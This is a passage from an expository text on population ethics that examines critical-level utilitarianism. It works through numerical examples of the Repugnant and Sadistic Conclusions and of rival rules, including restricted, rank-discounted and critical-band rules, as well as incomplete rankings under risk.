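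The second extension concerns a different kind of trade-off. Anyone who adds up utilities in a fixed population accepts that many small benefits can outweigh a few large losses. One can accept this for people who exist either way and still object to replacing excellent lives with a larger number of poor ones. A defender can also treat the Repugnant Conclusion as a serious objection to a theory without claiming that it rules the theory out. The remaining part of the argument is the comparison of ten people at 2 with a hundred at 3. There the critical-level rule has a disadvantage that total utilitarianism does not, and avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion has to be important enough to outweigh it.

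Spears and Budolfson say that existence independence might make the critical-level family the best one, but they leave open whether α should be zero or positive. Without the avoidance axiom, the remaining axioms do not require a positive α, so its defenders would have to argue for a positive value directly.

### Choosing the size of α

Even with the avoidance axiom, the axioms require only that α be positive. A critical level of 0.01 satisfies all of them, because no crowd at 0.005 can then be better than the ten people. But a crowd at 2 can still be better if it has at least 503 people, compared with 501 under total utilitarianism. A critical level of 150 also satisfies the axioms, although adding a person at 100 would then make the world worse.

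The smallest crowd that is better than the ten people at 100 depends on α as follows, with g(u) = u.

| Critical level | Crowd at 2 | Crowd at 11 | Crowd at 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 501 | 91 | 20 |
| 1 | 991 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | none | 901 | 22 |
| 50 | none | none | 501 |

Raising α from 10 to 50 prevents a huge population with lifetime utilities of 11 from ranking above a smaller, better-off one, but it also makes adding someone with a lifetime utility of 49 a change for the worse. The choice of α therefore depends on which result seems harder to accept. Blackorby and colleagues suspect that choosing a positive critical level is the ethical decision that matters in practice. The levels in their examples, such as 2 and 30, are only illustrations.

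One alternative is to use a range of critical levels, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga do in *The structure of critical sets*. On one version, a history is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range. With a range from 5 to 20, the ten people at 100 are better than any number of people at 2. But the rule cannot rank the ten against 901 people at 11, because the larger population is better at α = 5 and the ten are better at α = 20.

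Budolfson and Spears suggest treating the critical level as economists treat the discount rate in climate models, by testing a policy under several values. They expect many recommendations, such as eliminating carbon emissions quickly, to be the same across all plausible values. Where the recommendations differ, the test shows how sensitive they are to α.

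## A few bad lives against many modest ones: the main objection to a positive critical level

With a positive critical level, adding a person whose life is worth living but below that level counts as a loss. Enough of these small losses can outweigh the loss from a life of suffering. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, the critical level α is 30 and g(u) = u. A world with a single person at −30 has a value of −30 − 30 = −60, and a world with four people at 10 has a value of 4 × (10 − 30) = −80. The rule ranks the world with the single bad life higher, although all four people in the other world have lives worth living.

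The same thing happens however much suffering there is. A million people at −1,000 have a value of −1.03 billion, which is also the value of 51.5 million people at 10. If we add one more person at 10, the rule ranks the million terrible lives higher. In general, n people at a negative level ξ rank above m people at a positive level ε below α whenever m exceeds

n × [g(α) − g(ξ)] / [g(α) − g(ε)].

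This number is finite for any increasing g, but giving priority to the worse off makes it larger, sometimes enormously. With g(u) = 1 − 2⁻ᵘ, it takes about 1.1 trillion people at 10, rather than four, to rank below one person at −30.

### Two versions of the Sadistic Conclusion

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius named this problem the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). His version concerns adding people to a population without affecting anyone already in it. A rule leads to the conclusion if, under that rule, it can be better to add people with lives below neutrality than to add people with lives above it.

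Blackorby and colleagues compare whole populations instead. In their version, a rule leads to the Sadistic Conclusion if, for every population whose members all have the same negative level of wellbeing, some larger population whose members all have the same positive level is worse. Arrhenius calls a similar version the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, and he shows that a positive critical level leads to both this and his original Sadistic Conclusion.

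Critical-level rules satisfy existence independence, so the presence of other people makes no difference to the comparison. Under other rules it can matter a great deal. Suppose ten people, each with a utility of 100, exist whatever happens.

| Rule | Nobody added | One person at −30 added | Four people at 10 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 1,000 | 970 | 1,040 |
| Critical level α = 30 | 700 | 640 | 620 |
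| Average utilitarianism | 100 | 88.2 | 74.3 |

Average utilitarianism ranks adding the person at −30 above adding four people at 10, because the four would lower the average more. It therefore leads to Arrhenius's version of the conclusion. It avoids the whole-population version, since a population whose utilities are all positive always has a higher average than one whose utilities are all negative. Total utilitarianism avoids both versions.

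### The impossibility result

Blackorby and colleagues prove that no other rule can keep the advantages of a positive critical level without this implication, even if the only independence condition it satisfies is utility independence. That condition lets a ranking depend on how many unaffected people there are but not on how well off they are. Specifically, no rule satisfies the four basic axioms and utility independence, has no negative critical levels, and avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion.

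When g(u) = u, the basic axioms and utility independence imply that the critical level can vary only with population size. A history's value is then its total utility minus the sum of the critical levels that apply as each person is added. If the average of these levels came arbitrarily close to zero as the population grew, then for any population of excellent lives, some huge population of lives just above neutrality would be better. To avoid that, the average must stay above some positive number, so the total subtracted grows without limit. But then, for any population of bad lives, a large enough population with utilities close enough to zero is worse.

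For example, the rule from the story of Euclid's twin has a critical level of 0 for populations of up to three people and 9 for larger ones. Nine people with a utility of 1 each have a total utility of 9, and the rule subtracts 9 for each of the last five people added, which leaves −36. One person with a utility of −30 has a value of −30, so the rule ranks that population higher.

Arrhenius's version of the Sadistic Conclusion is even harder to avoid. Bossert and colleagues report a theorem from the 2005 book by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson. The theorem shows that any complete rule that has critical levels and ranks populations of equal size by total utility leads to either the Repugnant Conclusion or Arrhenius's Sadistic Conclusion, even without an independence axiom.

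### Three reasons for accepting it

Blackorby and colleagues keep existence independence and accept the Sadistic Conclusion. They argue that it follows from an explicit feature of the rule, which is that adding a person below the critical level makes the world worse. With α = 30, a world with one person at 10 has a value of −20 and ranks above a world with one person at −30, which has a value of −60. Each further person at 10 lowers the value by 20, so a world with four such people has a value of −80 and ranks below the world with one person at −30. Anyone who agrees that each addition makes the world worse should not be surprised that enough of them make it worse than a world with one bad life.

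This explains where the conclusion comes from, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that adding people at 10 is bad. It also assumes that the losses add up without limit. Someone could think that each additional modest life makes the world slightly worse and still deny that enough of them could be worse than a million lives of torment.

Blackorby and colleagues next argue that we need not worry about the Sadistic Conclusion if some feasible outcome has an average utility above α. That outcome has positive value, while populations made up entirely of bad lives, or entirely of modest lives below α, have negative value, so the rule will not choose either of them.

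This works for the whole-population version but not for Arrhenius's. In the table above, the average is well above 30 whichever group is added, yet the rule ranks adding the person at −30 above adding the four people at 10. Adding nobody is the best option if it is possible, with a value of 700, but if the only choice is between the two additions, creating the life of suffering ranks higher.

Their remaining argument is that avoiding both conclusions requires too much information. The impossibility result implies that any rule that avoids both and has no negative critical levels must violate utility independence, so its rankings can depend on how well off the long dead were. This is a real drawback, for the reasons Euclid's case illustrates. But the argument about choice has a similar drawback, because knowing that the average utility of everyone who ever lives is above α also requires information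 about the long dead.

### A rule that avoids the whole-population version

Blackorby and colleagues also construct the rule they would choose if they had to avoid both conclusions. This rule, which they call restricted critical-level utilitarianism, calculates a history's value in one of three ways, depending on average utility.

| Average utility | Value of the history |
|---|---|
| Above α | Sum of (utility − α) |
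| Above zero but not above α | Average utility ÷ α, minus 1 |
| Zero or below | Total utility minus 1 |

The values in the first row are positive, those in the second are above −1 but no higher than 0, and those in the third are −1 or lower. A population with a positive average therefore always ranks above one with a negative average. With α = 30, four people at 10 now have a value of about −0.67, and one person at −30 has a value of −31.

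But this rule makes the family's choice depend on Euclid's lifetime utility. Suppose α = 2. If his utility was 10, history x, in which the family helps the first child, has a value of 15 and history y has a value of 14, so x is better. If it was −14, the values are −4 and −3, so y is better. (The 2001 working paper misprints the value of y in the first case as 18, which would make y better there too.) The ranking switches at −8, as it does under averaging, because both averages are then between 0 and 2 and the rule ranks the histories by those averages.

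The restricted rule also fails to avoid Arrhenius's version. If ten people at 100 already exist and α is 30, the average stays above 30 whichever group is added. The restricted rule therefore gives the same values as the ordinary one, 640 and 620, and ranks adding the person at −30 higher. This weakens the case for giving up existence independence, because that removes only one version of the problem. Blackorby and colleagues prefer the ordinary rule because they consider existence independence more important than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion.

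### Giving less weight to the better off

The restricted rule changes its formula at certain averages. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, use one formula throughout but limit how much any number of similar lives can add to or subtract from a history's value. They order people from worst off to best off and multiply each person's term, g(u) − g(α), by a weight that shrinks at each step up the order. With a discount factor of 0.95, the worst-off person's weight is 0.95, the next person's is 0.95², and so on. These weights never add up to more than 19, however many people there are.

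The rule can therefore avoid the Repugnant Conclusion even with α = 0. If g(u) = u, ten people at utility 100 have a value of about 762, while a population at utility 2 can never exceed 38, however large it is. With α = 0, any population of good lives has a positive value and any population of bad lives has a negative one. If α is positive, a large population of modest lives can have a negative value, but that value has a lower limit, so sufficiently terrible lives always rank below it.

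Arrhenius's version remains a problem. With the same discount factor and α = 0, adding one person at −30 to the ten people at 100 gives a value of about 696, while adding four people at 10 gives about 656. Each added person moves the ten up the order and reduces their weights, so adding four people reduces those weights more than adding one does.

Asheim and Zuber give up existence independence for people in the middle of the distribution, but keep the same requirements as Spears and Stefánsson for the worst off and the best off. In the family's case, with a discount factor of 0.95 and α = 0, x is better if Euclid's utility was 10 and y is better if it was 5.

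The weights also become extreme in large populations. The 101st person from the bottom has about 0.6% of the weight of the worst-off person, so a discount factor that gives sensible answers for a village could give almost no weight to nearly everyone in a country. Asheim and Zuber show that if we copy two populations enough times, the rule ranks the copies as a version of leximin would, with the worst off taking priority over everyone else.

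### Avoiding both conclusions, including Arrhenius's version

Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, constructs complete rules that also avoid Arrhenius's version. One of them adds two numbers. The first rises with total transformed utility but has an upper limit. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's utilities, or zero if anyone's life is neutral or worse. The rule satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and a strong form of continuity. Under it, transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one never makes an outcome worse, provided their order does not change.

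The rule has strange results, though. Suppose the first number is 0 when total utility is 0 and never reaches 1. A trillion people at 100 then have a value of more than 100. Adding one person with a neutral life reduces the geometric mean to 0 and the value to less than 1. A single person at 2 has a value of more than 2, so the rule ranks a world with only that person above one with the trillion people at 100 and the neutral person. Sakamoto raises a similar objection and considers this fragility implausible.

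Sakamoto also proves that no continuous rule can avoid this kind of fragility if it satisfies the two mild conditions about equal distributions under which Pareto plus implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A rule that avoids Arrhenius's version must treat adding one person just above neutrality as at least as good as adding a thousand people just below it, and adding a thousand just above as at least as good as adding one just below. If the rule is continuous, it must then treat adding one neutral person and adding a thousand as equally good.

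If raising the ten people at 100 to 200 could make up for adding one neutral person, it would also make up for adding 1,990 neutral people. Dividing the 2,000 units equally would give 2,000 people 1 unit each, and raising them all to 2 would be a further improvement. So 2,000 people at 2 would be better than ten people at 100. If the same could be done for every population and every positive level, the Repugnant Conclusion would follow. To avoid it under a continuous rule, there must be some happy population for which no gain to its members, however large, could make up for adding one neutral life.

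Another of Sakamoto's rules violates continuity. It ranks populations first by the lives at or below neutrality and uses all other lives only to break ties. Under this rule, one life slightly below neutrality outweighs any gain to any number of happy people.

Critical-level rules have one kind of consistency that averaging lacks. Averaging ranks four people at 10 above one person at −30 when we compare the groups on their own, but reverses the ranking when we add each group to ten people at 100. Existence independence is the requirement that no such reversals occur. Sakamoto proves that if a rule meets this requirement and the two mild conditions, and has at least one critical level, it must rank a large enough crowd just above some fixed level higher than any given population. Defenders of a positive critical level already accept this for lives just above α.

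### Leaving some outcomes unranked

All the rules so far are complete: they rank every pair of histories. Broome objected in 1992 that a single critical level is hard to identify and justify. Bossert and colleagues recount that Blackorby and Donaldson replied by proposing an interval of levels, which they developed with Bossert in 1996 and later called a critical band. As with the range from 5 to 20 considered earlier, the rule ranks histories of different sizes only when every level in the band gives the same ranking. If an added person's utility is inside the band, the histories with and without that person are unranked, so neither is better and they are not equally good.

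With a band from 0 to 30, one person at −30 ranks above four people at 10 at a critical level of 30 but below them at a critical level of 0, so the rule leaves the two populations unranked. The conditions that Bossert and colleagues prove imply that a band avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and Arrhenius's version of the Sadistic Conclusion exactly when its lower end is at or below zero and its upper end is above zero. Such a band also satisfies the mere addition principle, since it never ranks adding a life above neutrality as a change for the worse.

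Yet the rule avoids these conclusions only in the sense that it does not rank the unattractive option higher. With the same band, it also does not rank four people at 10 above one person at −30, or ten people at 100 above 501 people at 2. It satisfies existence independence, so the parent can ignore Euclid, but it does not rank x against y, because y is better by one unit at a critical level of 0 and x is better by 29 at a critical level of 30. No band that avoids both conclusions can rank x above y, because such a band must extend down to zero, and y is better at every critical level below 1.

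Bossert and colleagues show that critical bands are a special case of their threshold rules, in which the required gap between two critical-level sums can depend on the difference in population size. A band from 0 to 30 is equivalent to setting the critical level α at 15 and requiring a gap of at least 15 for each additional person in the larger population.

A constant threshold leaves fewer large differences unranked but does not avoid the Sadistic Conclusion. If α is 15 and the threshold is 100, one person at −30 has a value of −45 and 29 people at 10 have a value of −145. The difference reaches the threshold, so the rule ranks the single bad life as better. Every threshold rule with a positive α avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion too, the threshold must be at least α times the difference in population size. With α = 15, two populations that differ by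 a billion people would remain unranked unless their sums differed by at least 15 billion.

### A problem for incomplete rankings under risk

In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (2024), Lederman, Tarsney and Spears use choices under risk to argue against such gaps. A version of their example uses a fair coin and three possible people.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
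|---|---|---|
| First | Ann at 15, Ben at 16, Cara at 16 | Ann at 15 |
| Second | Ann at 15, Ben at 15 | Ann at 15, Cara at 15 |

Ann is certain to exist in both lotteries and has the same utility in each. In each lottery, Ben and Cara each have a 1/2 chance of existing, but if they exist they are better off in the first. An axiom called Personal Good therefore ranks the first lottery higher. It applies when each person's chance of existing is the same in both lotteries, some people have better prospects in one, and everyone else's prospects are the same in both.

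With a critical band from 0 to 30, however, the rule cannot rank either outcome of the first lottery against either outcome of the second. Three people are better than two at a critical level of 0 and worse at 30, while Ann alone is worse than two people at 0 and better at 30. Under an axiom called Negative Dominance, one lottery cannot be better than another if none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the other. The first lottery therefore cannot be better than the second, which contradicts Personal Good.

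Lederman and colleagues prove a general result about rankings that compare lotteries by their expected values under one or more value functions. On these rankings, one lottery is at least as good as another only if all the functions agree. The only such rankings that satisfy the basic axioms, Personal Good and Negative Dominance are the expected critical-level rules, each with a single critical level. The result does not determine whether that level should be zero or positive. But a level of zero leads to the Repugnant Conclusion and a positive level leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, so anyone who adopted a band of critical levels to avoid both would have to accept one of them.

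A defender of bands can reject Negative Dominance. Lederman and colleagues say it is hard to explain why a lottery would be better when none of its outcomes is at least as good as any outcome of the alternative. But a fairly natural explanation in this case is that the first lottery's expected value is one unit higher at every critical level in the band. One could also reject Personal Good on egalitarian grounds, or deny that we can infer anything from rankings of lotteries about how to rank outcomes that are certain.
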